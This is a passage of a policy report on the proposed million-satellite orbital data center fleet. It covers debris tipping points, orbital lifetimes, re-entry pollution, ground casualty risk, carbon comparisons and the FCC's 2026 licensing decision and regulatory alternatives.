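This can give a shell two stable conditions at the same launch rate, one with little debris and one with a lot. Above a certain launch rate, the shell tips into the high-debris condition. Cutting launches slightly afterwards doesn't bring it back, because collision avoidance now works badly. In an example with a 5 percent baseline failure rate, operators have to cut launches to 26 percent below the tipping point for the shell to recover.

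Better collision avoidance lets operators launch more before they reach the tipping point, but makes it harder to recover once they pass it. In the model, reducing the baseline failure rate from 5 percent to 0.5 percent lets operators launch 27 percent more before tipping, but they then have to cut launches by 39 percent to recover. These numbers illustrate the model and don't describe any real orbital shell.

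The model also suggests that the number of fragments would stay low for a while after the launch rate passes the tipping point and then jump, so the warning would come late. The delay shrinks only with the cube root of how fast launches are growing. If they grow eight times as fast, the delay halves, and the launch rate is four times as far past the tipping point when the number of fragments jumps. Companies launched 2,695 satellites in 2024 and 4,434 in 2025, and SpaceX would have to launch about 200,000 a year to maintain a full Starmind.

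### Years or centuries in orbit

Drag is the only thing that removes most debris. An object in a circular orbit loses height at a rate of

ρCvr(A/m)

with the same symbols as before, so light, flat objects fall faster than compact ones. A tumbling SpaceX data center would have about 0.13 square meters of area per kilogram, roughly twice as much as a recent Starlink satellite. A compact metal fragment might have 0.01. With typical air densities and average solar activity, the formula gives these approximate lifetimes:

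| Starting altitude | Dead data center satellite | Compact fragment |
|---|---|---|
| 550 km | 5 months | 5 years |
| 700 km | 4 years | 50 years |
| 800 km | 15 years | 200 years |
| 900 km | 40 years | 550 years |
| 1,000 km | 90 years | 1,200 years |

Fragments of destroyed satellites can stay in orbit for many years. In 2007, China destroyed its own Fengyun-1C satellite in a missile test at an altitude between 800 and 1,000 km. In 2009, a dead Russian satellite hit a working Iridium communications satellite at about 790 km. Gopalan and Honnappa report that about 2,100 of the more than 3,500 pieces from the test are still in orbit, as are about 700 of the more than 2,300 from the collision. In November 2024, 17 years after the test, the International Space Station had to move to avoid a piece of Fengyun-1C.

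Fragments also spread above and below the height where they form. *Space Sustainability* reports that debris from the 2009 collision spread across altitudes from 200 km to 1,700 km. A breakup at the top of Starmind's range could therefore endanger satellites and astronauts far below.

SpaceX is lowering many of its Starlink satellites to make collisions less likely, but most of Starmind's altitude bands are higher than Starlink's. Atmospheric drag would remove most dead satellites and debris at 550 km within a few years, but near 1,000 km, operators would still have to avoid them in the 22nd century.

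### What failed satellites would add

If 1 percent of a million satellites failed, that generation alone would leave 10,000 dead satellites, close to the number in today's Starlink fleet. If each satellite lasted five years, SpaceX would launch 200,000 replacements a year, and 2,000 of those would fail. If all the failures happened at 550 km, about 800 dead satellites would be in orbit at a time. At 1,000 km, they would build up toward 180,000 over the following century or so, unless collisions broke them up first.

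Operators can fairly reply that most failures do not leave a satellite adrift. Lewis cites the astronomer Jonathan McDowell's records, which show failure rates of 1.3 percent for Starlink and 0.3 percent for OneWeb, and notes that relatively few of Starlink's failures affected steering or disposal. If one in ten did, SpaceX would lose control of 260 satellites a year out of 200,000, and the long-term total at 1,000 km would be about 23,000.

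Lewis accepts that operators are meeting their regulators' debris requirements and that some go further. SpaceX steers its satellites until they re-enter, which is safer than the usual practice of switching them off in a lower orbit and letting them fall within five years. But AI1 is a new and much larger design, and early models may fail more often than mature ones.

No company could clean up failures on this scale with present technology. According to Gopalan and Honnappa, nobody has yet removed a piece of debris from orbit. The missions closest to doing so cost about $100 million each and target one or a few large objects. At that price, removing 10,000 dead satellites, one per mission, would cost about $1 trillion.

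The World Economic Forum's *Clear Orbit, Secure Future* (2026) estimates that space debris could cost up to $42.3 billion over the next decade. According to David's *Report crowded orbits a call to action on space debris*, the chance of a serious collision by 2032 could reach 29 percent in some altitude zones without countermeasures. The Forum published its forecast on 26 January, four days before SpaceX applied to launch Starmind. The estimated cost averages about $4 billion a year, less than 1 percent of the $686 billion global space economy. Operators therefore have little financial reason to hold back, especially since others would bear much of the cost.

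### Two hundred thousand re-entries a year

Satellites that do not fail also have to come down. A fleet of a million satellites, each lasting five years, would produce 200,000 re-entries a year, or one about every two and a half minutes. At three tons each, the satellites would bring down 600,000 tons a year. *New Avenues of Space Sustainability* puts the mass of everything now in orbit at just over 17,400 tons, so Starmind alone would send that much into the atmosphere every 11 days.

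Even the 36,000 satellites that SpaceX could sustain under the FAA's present launch limit would send almost 22,000 tons back into the atmosphere each year, more than the total mass in orbit today.

Most of a satellite vaporizes during re-entry. Its aluminum burns into fine particles of aluminum oxide, which can drift down into the stratosphere, where the ozone layer is. The particles' surfaces may help chlorine destroy ozone, and the particles may also absorb or reflect sunlight. If a third of each satellite were aluminum and all of that aluminum burned, a full Starmind would release close to 400,000 tons of aluminum oxide a year.

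Forethought estimates that 100 gigawatts of data centers in orbit would deposit 30 to 70 times as much aluminum oxide as current plans for large constellations. It cites research suggesting possible effects on ozone, temperatures in the mesosphere (the layer above the stratosphere) and the polar vortex, the ring of winds that circles each pole in winter. Mongabay's *Rush to put AI data centers in space poses poorly understood dangers* (2026) also lists possible harm to ecosystems on land and in water, and describes the toll as "as yet undefined".

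The amount of metal is much easier to predict than its effects. Scientists still have to establish how large the particles are, how long they stay up and how strongly they react with ozone. Speakers at a July Secure World Foundation panel on orbital data centers called for evidence-based study of the effects on the atmosphere.

Forethought suggests that if the pollution proves dangerous, operators could move old satellites to a graveyard orbit instead of burning them up. A full Starmind would add a million dead satellites to that orbit every five years, high enough that drag would not bring them down for many centuries. The satellites could not avoid one another, so reducing pollution this way would increase the risk of collisions. Smaller fleets, longer-lived satellites or less aluminum would avoid this tradeoff.

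### Danger on the ground

Parts that do not burn up can hit people. ICEF discusses this danger in a separate text box, alongside its chapter on debris. US guidelines generally accept up to a 1-in-10,000 chance that a re-entering satellite will injure or kill someone. For a single satellite that is a small risk. If all 200,000 re-entries a year only just met the guideline, the expected number of casualties would be

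200,000 × 1/10,000 = 20 a year

To keep the expected number to one in ten years, each satellite would have to reach odds of 1 in 2 million.

SpaceX could do much better than the guideline if its satellites burned up completely, or if it steered them down over empty ocean. But AI1 may be harder to burn up than a Starlink satellite because it is much heavier. Carbon fiber radiators could also increase the amount of surviving debris, because carbon fiber tends to survive re-entry better than aluminum.

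### Is it a tenth of the carbon?

Supporters sometimes claim that orbital data centers would emit a tenth as much carbon as data centers on Earth that run on fossil fuels. The claim compares the carbon from building and launching satellites with the carbon from burning fuel for electricity every day. It leaves out the computers because both kinds of data center need them.

A rough calculation supports the claim. A Starship burns about 4,500 tons of propellant per flight, according to Forethought. Roughly 1,000 tons of that is methane, which produces about 2,700 tons of carbon dioxide when burned, and the rest is oxygen. Maintaining 10 gigawatts in orbit takes between 400 launches a year, if the satellites are as light as SpaceX says, and 700, ICEF's estimate. Each year's replacement satellites would also need about 3 gigawatts of new solar panels, and making these emits roughly half a ton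 to a ton of carbon dioxide per kilowatt.

| 10 gigawatts of computing | Carbon dioxide, million tons a year |
|---|---|
| On the ground, powered by efficient gas plants | 35 |
| In orbit: launches | 1.1–1.9 |
| In orbit: making solar panels | 1.5–3 |
| In orbit: total | 2.6–4.9 |

The total for orbit is between a seventh and a thirteenth of the total for gas. The orbital total would be somewhat higher if it included emissions from producing the propellant and building the rest of the satellites and rockets.

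Forethought's environmental appendix is more favorable, estimating that running a data center on a gas-powered grid would emit 20 to 45 times as much as building and replacing an equivalent orbital fleet. The advantage shrinks to between two and five times against a data center on the ground with its own solar panels and some gas backup, and a fully renewable data center on the ground would be cleaner than one in orbit. "A tenth" is therefore a reasonable estimate for a company whose only alternative is gas.

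Carbon dioxide is only part of a rocket's effect on the climate. Rocket exhaust also contains black carbon, or soot, which absorbs sunlight. Rain washes soot near the ground out of the air within days or weeks, but rockets leave some soot in the stratosphere, where it can stay for years and warm the surrounding air. A ton of soot there is much more harmful than a ton from a power plant, and the warming can also affect ozone.

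Forethought considers rocket soot negligible at present launch rates but thinks it could matter at thousands of Starship launches a year. A full Starmind would need about 4,000 launches a year, burning 18 million tons of propellant. Methane burns more cleanly than most earlier rocket fuels, but if it left even 100 grams of soot per ton of propellant, those launches would produce 1,800 tons of soot a year. The one-tenth figure does not include this soot.

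## Whether regulators should allow the fleets

No US agency is responsible for weighing soot, debris and the night sky together before a fleet is launched. According to Tokos, the FAA oversees launches, the FCC licenses satellites and manages their radio frequencies, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration looks after the government's own satellite systems. The FAA studies how rockets affect the area around a launch site, but it generally leaves the satellites on board to the FCC. The FCC's ruling on Starmind was therefore the closest thing to a decision on whether the fleet should exist.

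### Who can say no

Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, each country is responsible for what its companies do in space and must authorize and supervise them. A company doesn't need permission from the other countries its satellites pass over, so only the US government can refuse permission to the five US companies planning data center fleets.

The Communications Act of 1934 lets the FCC license radio transmissions that serve the public interest, but the FCC does not license lasers. Starmind needed FCC approval because its satellites carry a backup radio as well as lasers. If a company could run its satellites by laser alone, the FCC might have no authority over them.

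In the past, the FCC read "public interest" broadly. It has required plans for limiting debris since 2004, and when it authorized 7,500 second-generation Starlink satellites in December 2022, it told SpaceX to coordinate with the National Science Foundation on protecting optical telescopes. But on 22 July 2026, the commissioners voted 3–0 to focus their oversight more narrowly on radio spectrum, interference, national security and debris, according to Akin Gump's *Space Law, Regulation and Policy Update* (2026). The House Science Committee had objected.

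### From application to license

SpaceX applied on 30 January 2026. The FCC accepted the application for review five days later and gave the public until 6 March to comment. SpaceX also asked to skip the "processing round", in which the FCC invites rivals to file for the same frequencies and considers all applications together. SpaceX argued that a quick license would bring the benefits sooner, and that its launch record made those benefits "foreseeable rather than speculative".

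The AAS and two competing satellite operators, Viasat and Amazon's Kuiper Systems, opposed the application. EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026) lists their concerns as debris, collisions and possible effects on astronomy. The two companies also had commercial reasons to object. ESO objects mainly to the total number of satellites. In July, Hainaut proposed a limit of about 100,000 satellites from all countries, all too faint to see, while SpaceX alone requested ten times that number.

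SpaceX narrowed its proposed range of orbits while the FCC was considering the plan. The company first asked for orbits anywhere between 500 and 2,000 km. In March it described four groups of satellites between 686 and 1,002 km, and the FCC asked whether this was the exact layout or SpaceX wanted more flexibility. The detailed list SpaceX sent in May went no higher than 1,002 km, which became the ceiling in the license. The lower ceiling benefited stargazers, whatever the FCC's reason for asking about the layout.

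### What the FCC granted

Staff at the FCC's Space Bureau issued the order, DA 26-1273, on 25 November under delegated authority, without a vote of the commissioners. The table combines terms from Smith's *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026), CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* and Canales's *Starmind* (2026).

| Subject | Terms |
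|---|---|
| Fleet | Up to 1,000,000 satellites in six shells between 500 and 1,002 km |
| Radio | Backup and emergency control only; SpaceX must immediately stop any transmission that causes documented harmful interference |
| Deadlines | First satellite by November 2033, 100,000 by November 2035, 500,000 by November 2038, all by November 2040 |
| Length of license | 15 years from the date SpaceX certifies that its first satellite works |
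| Debris | Plan accepted only for orbits below 600 km |
| Reports to the FCC | Twice a year |
| Bond | None |

The debris term could be the most important. Canales, a satellite analyst who used to work at Viasat, points out that SpaceX's layout puts nearly all the satellites above 600 km. The FCC also postponed a decision on SpaceX's request to leave some dead satellites in high orbits, or in orbit around the Sun, instead of burning them up in the atmosphere. So SpaceX will apparently need further approval before it can fill the higher shells. Headlines about a million approved satellites tend to omit this. Keeping the early satellites low would be sensible, because drag removes dead ones far sooner there than near 1,000 km.

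The deadlines do nothing to slow SpaceX down. They set minimum numbers, so that a company can't hold frequencies it doesn't use, and they match the timetable of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio use. Going from 100,000 satellites to 500,000 in three years would take

400,000/(50 × 3) ≈ 2,700

The launch estimate assumes that each Starship carries 50 satellites and that none of them replace old ones. US authorities have so far cleared about 145 Starship launches a year. If SpaceX misses the 2035 deadline, its license could shrink a good deal.

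The missing bond makes little difference. The FCC used to require a bond of at most $5 million from the operator of a constellation, which would hardly have influenced a project that could cost trillions.

### How the FCC answered the astronomers

Smith reports that the FCC ruled that effects on astronomy and the environment are outside its jurisdiction. Published accounts of the FCC's conditions mention no limit on satellite brightness. SpaceX must immediately stop a Starmind satellite from transmitting if it disrupts another company's radio link, but doesn't have to change a satellite that spoils a telescope's image.

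The FCC cited investment and American leadership in AI as reasons for its approval. Its chairman, Brendan Carr, said the decision "opens a bold new frontier" for computing infrastructure. But AI leadership, like starlight, has nothing to do with radio. The FCC also declined to judge whether data centers in orbit make commercial sense, according to Canales. That is hard to reconcile with its reasons for approval, because most of the promised benefits won't arrive if the satellites never pay for themselves.

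The FCC's best defense is that it may consider broad benefits when judging the public interest, but would need clearer authority from Congress to dictate a satellite's paint or panel angle. Courts have also become stricter with agencies since 2024, when the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. But the FCC still enforces its debris rules, which rest on the same broad public-interest power that a brightness rule would.

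The AAS said on the day of the order that it was "disheartened and dismayed", and that the decision would undermine decades of federal investment in telescopes. Brogan also quotes the society as being "gravely concerned about the future of federally funded astronomical research". The AAS believes the FCC must take telescopes into account because no other licensing agency can. That is a gap in the law, but it doesn't prove that the FCC already has the power to fill it. Congress could settle this by giving that power to the FCC or another body.

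An astronomer in Deccan Chronicle's *Musk Gets Nod for 1 Million Satellites* (2026) blamed the FCC's approval of SpaceX's 1 million satellites on a satellite boom, an AI bubble and the Trump administration's disregard for environmental regulation. Elon Musk called the satellites a "great asset to America and the world", according to CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites* (2026).

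Because staff issued the order, opponents must ask the commissioners to review it before they can take it to court. They have 30 days, until late December, to ask. The commissioners voted unanimously in July for a narrower role, so a challenge probably has a better chance in court than before the commission.

The FCC is still reviewing the applications from Starcloud, Blue Origin and the other US companies. If it applies the same reasoning, the satellites' effect on the sky won't count against these applications either.

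### Whether environmental law applies

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions before making them. It does not require them to choose the least harmful option, so an agency can conclude that a project would do serious damage and still approve it.

Since 1986 the FCC has treated most of its licenses, including those for satellites, as too minor to need an environmental study. In 2022 the GAO recommended that the FCC check whether this still made sense for large constellations. Lawyers raised the issue again early in the Starmind case. Whitehouse, Fitzgerland and Bear (2026), in *Comment*, addressed whether the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) covered the application. Dinah Bear is a former general counsel of the White House council that oversees the law.

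The FCC then voted to exempt satellite licensing from NEPA reviews, as SatNews' *FCC Votes to Exempt Satellite Licensing from NEPA Environmental Reviews* (2026) reported on 1 October. Eight weeks later, the Space Bureau approved Starmind without a NEPA review.

The exemption's best legal support is a 2023 amendment in which Congress excluded decisions whose effects fall entirely outside US jurisdiction, since no country owns the orbits. But the critics have the better argument on the plain wording, because some of the effects would fall within the United States. SpaceX launches from Texas, Florida and California. Its satellites would burn up in the shared atmosphere, and their light would reach people and federally funded telescopes in the United States.

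The FCC could reply that the FAA already studies launches. It could also cite a 2025 Supreme Court decision, which held that agencies need not study the effects of separate projects and that judges should give them wide latitude in deciding how far a review should go. These arguments are reasonable for rocket exhaust but much weaker for reflected light and re-entry pollution, which come from the satellites the FCC itself licenses.

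Past cases favor the FCC. In 2022, a federal appeals court dismissed Viasat's environmental challenge to a Starlink license because Viasat was not the right party to bring it. In 2024, the same court upheld the FCC's decision not to study the effects of 7,500 second-generation Starlink satellites, rejecting a challenge from the International Dark-Sky Association. Starmind is more than 130 times as large as that group of satellites, so a court could rule differently. But opponents now also have to overcome the new exemption.

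### Approve now and fix problems later

Supporters of quick approval can point out that a license doesn't mean a million satellites will be launched. Canales expects a pilot fleet at most. Launching a few thousand satellites would show how bright they are, how often they fail and whether anyone wants to buy computing from them, which no study on paper can establish. Much of the visible damage would also be reversible, because the working satellites would be gone within about five years if SpaceX stopped replacing them.

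Supporters of the fleets can also argue that refusing permission would hand the business to other countries. In December 2025, Chinese applicants notified the ITU of plans for about 200,000 satellites. The argument is good against an indefinite ban but weak against a delay of a year or two, because no Chinese company has a rocket that can launch satellites on SpaceX's scale.

This approach requires someone with the power to order the fixes. The FCC has just ruled that it can't act on brightness, so corrections would depend on SpaceX's goodwill or a new law. SpaceX did darken Starlink without a binding limit. By the time a fleet reached tens of thousands of satellites, though, the company would have customers relying on it and factories built around the existing design. Fixing problems later also doesn't work for debris at 1,000 km, because it stays in orbit.

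### Approve in stages

A staged license would let SpaceX launch a limited number of satellites, then more if measurements showed that the first ones met agreed limits. This is closest to what Sandalow, the ICEF roadmap's lead author, favors. The FCC did something similar with second-generation Starlink, authorizing 7,500 satellites in 2022 and another 7,500 in January 2026.

The size of the first stage should depend on what regulators need to learn. If n satellites complete their missions without SpaceX losing control of any, regulators can be 95 percent confident that the true rate of loss is below about 3/n.

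| Question | Satellites needed |
|---|---|
| How bright is the design? | One, though several in different orbits would be better |
| Does SpaceX lose control of fewer than 1 percent? | About 300, with no losses |
| Does it lose control of fewer than 0.1 percent? | About 3,000, with no losses |
| What do re-entries do to the ozone layer? | Unclear; laboratory work and sampling of the upper air can start before launch |

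Even if only 0.1 percent were lost, a generation of a million satellites would leave 1,000 adrift. A first stage of about 3,000 satellites below 600 km therefore seems reasonable, because it is large enough to test reliability and atmospheric drag would bring down most dead satellites within a few years.

Companies would object that investors won't pay for a factory when the license covers only 3,000 satellites. Starlink's growth under limited licenses suggests that investors will, if the conditions for the next stage are clear from the start. Slow damage is a harder problem for this approach, because debris can build up for years before collisions become frequent. A good result from the first stage therefore wouldn't prove that a fleet a hundred times as large would be safe.

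The Secure World Foundation, which works on space sustainability, takes a similar position. Its paper *To ODC or Not to ODC* (2026) supports commercial innovation but recommends caution in authorizing the new fleets, because they represent "a qualitative shift in the scale" of what companies propose to operate. In its comments on the applications, the foundation called for a review that covers launches, re-entries and the combined effect of the fleets on astronomy.

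### Refuse until a full review

Environmental and scientific groups want environmental reviews before regulators approve the fleets. Gohd (2026), in *'Reckless' space-based data centers lack environmental review, drawing criticism*, reported their demand for federal reviews in July and quoted the view that approving a million data centers without one is "reckless". After the FCC issued its approval order, Common Dreams' *Environmental Advocates, Astronomers Denounce FCC Approval* (2026) reported further criticism of the missing review. The groups' best argument is that some of the possible harm would be permanent on any human timescale, and that a review would be a small burden by comparison.

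A review would not have delayed SpaceX for long. Since 2023, the law has generally given agencies two years to finish even the most detailed kind of review. If the FCC had begun one when it accepted the application in February 2026, it would have been due in February 2028, a few months after SpaceX expects to launch its first full AI1 satellites. The FCC's deadline for the first satellite is more than five years after that.

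However, a study finished before any satellite flew would have to guess at its brightness. The brightest estimate for AI1 is 6.2 magnitudes brighter than SpaceX's target, a factor of

100^(6.2/5) ≈ 300

Regulators could learn much more from a review about re-entry pollution, since the mass of metal doesn't depend on how dark the satellites are. So the groups' demand is most convincing as a condition for a large fleet. Regulators could allow a small first stage while scientists study the atmosphere, and withhold approval for the next stage until both sets of results are available. This would hardly delay SpaceX if the fleet grows as slowly as its critics expect.

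### What a cautious license would contain

In its roadmap, ICEF's overall advice to policymakers and industry is to proceed with great caution. The obvious tools for a regulator following that advice are brightness limits, environmental assessment before approval, caps on the number of satellites, and international standards. Starmind's license contains little of this.

| Measure | Starmind's license |
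|---|---|
| Brightness limit | None reported |
| Environmental assessment before approval | No |
| Cap on numbers | One million, with no smaller first stage |
| Debris safeguards | Partly: the FCC has accepted the plan only below 600 km |
| International standards | Partly: the deadlines match the ITU's, but no binding standard for brightness exists |

The cap is far too high to protect the sky, by Hainaut's estimate. The 600 km restriction may protect it better in practice, but only until the FCC accepts a debris plan for the higher shells.

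### One country's license and everyone's sky

The United States covers less than 2 percent of Earth's surface, so a satellite in a near-polar orbit spends nearly all its time over the oceans and other countries, whose people had no vote on the officials who approved it. Musk's companies already control about two thirds of all active satellites, according to a report in the Independent cited in *FCC Approves One Million Musk Satellites* (Grossman, 2026).

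International law offers those countries little help. The Outer Space Treaty requires states to show "due regard" for one another's interests and to consult if they expect to cause harmful interference with other countries' use or exploration of space. Chile, which hosts ESO's telescopes, could argue that astronomy is a form of exploration, but lawyers disagree about whether observing from the ground counts. A related 1972 treaty makes countries pay for damage their satellites cause to people and property, but it was written for crashes and would be very hard to apply to a bright trail across an image.

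The main forum for new rules is the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space. One of its subcommittees has put dark and quiet skies on its agenda for 2025 to 2029. The committee has more than 100 members and works by consensus, so any member, including the United States, can block a proposal. Its last major set of guidelines on keeping space usable, adopted in 2019, is voluntary. An agreement by 2029 would still come well before SpaceX's deadline for 100,000 satellites.

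The IAU has already done much of the technical work. It set up a center in 2022 to protect the sky from satellite interference, and it recommends a brightness limit that most current satellites fail to meet. Governments could write that limit into their licenses now, but the IAU is a professional body and can't make them do so. *Crowded Orbits, Fading Skies* (2026), from the University of Cambridge's business school, describes the result as an "international governance vacuum" on both brightness and debris. It also counts more than 1.7 million satellites in current FCC filings. Speakers at a July panel covered in Broadband Breakfast's *Space Experts Call for Government Action as Space Data Centers Emerge* (2026) also called for countries to cooperate on the new fleets.

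Other countries have some commercial leverage. Starmind's results would reach users largely through Starlink, which needs permission to operate in each country it serves. A government could make that permission depend on the brightness of all of SpaceX's satellites. In June 2025, the European Commission proposed a space law that would require operators, including foreign companies that sell space services in the EU, to limit light pollution. A small country that refused permission on its own would mostly deprive its own citizens of internet service, but losing a market the size of Europe would be costly for SpaceX.

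No one would control the total number of satellites even if national licenses were stricter. The FCC considers applications from US companies one at a time, and China decides on those from its own companies. Ten fleets of 50,000 satellites could all comply with their licenses and still total five times Hainaut's limit.
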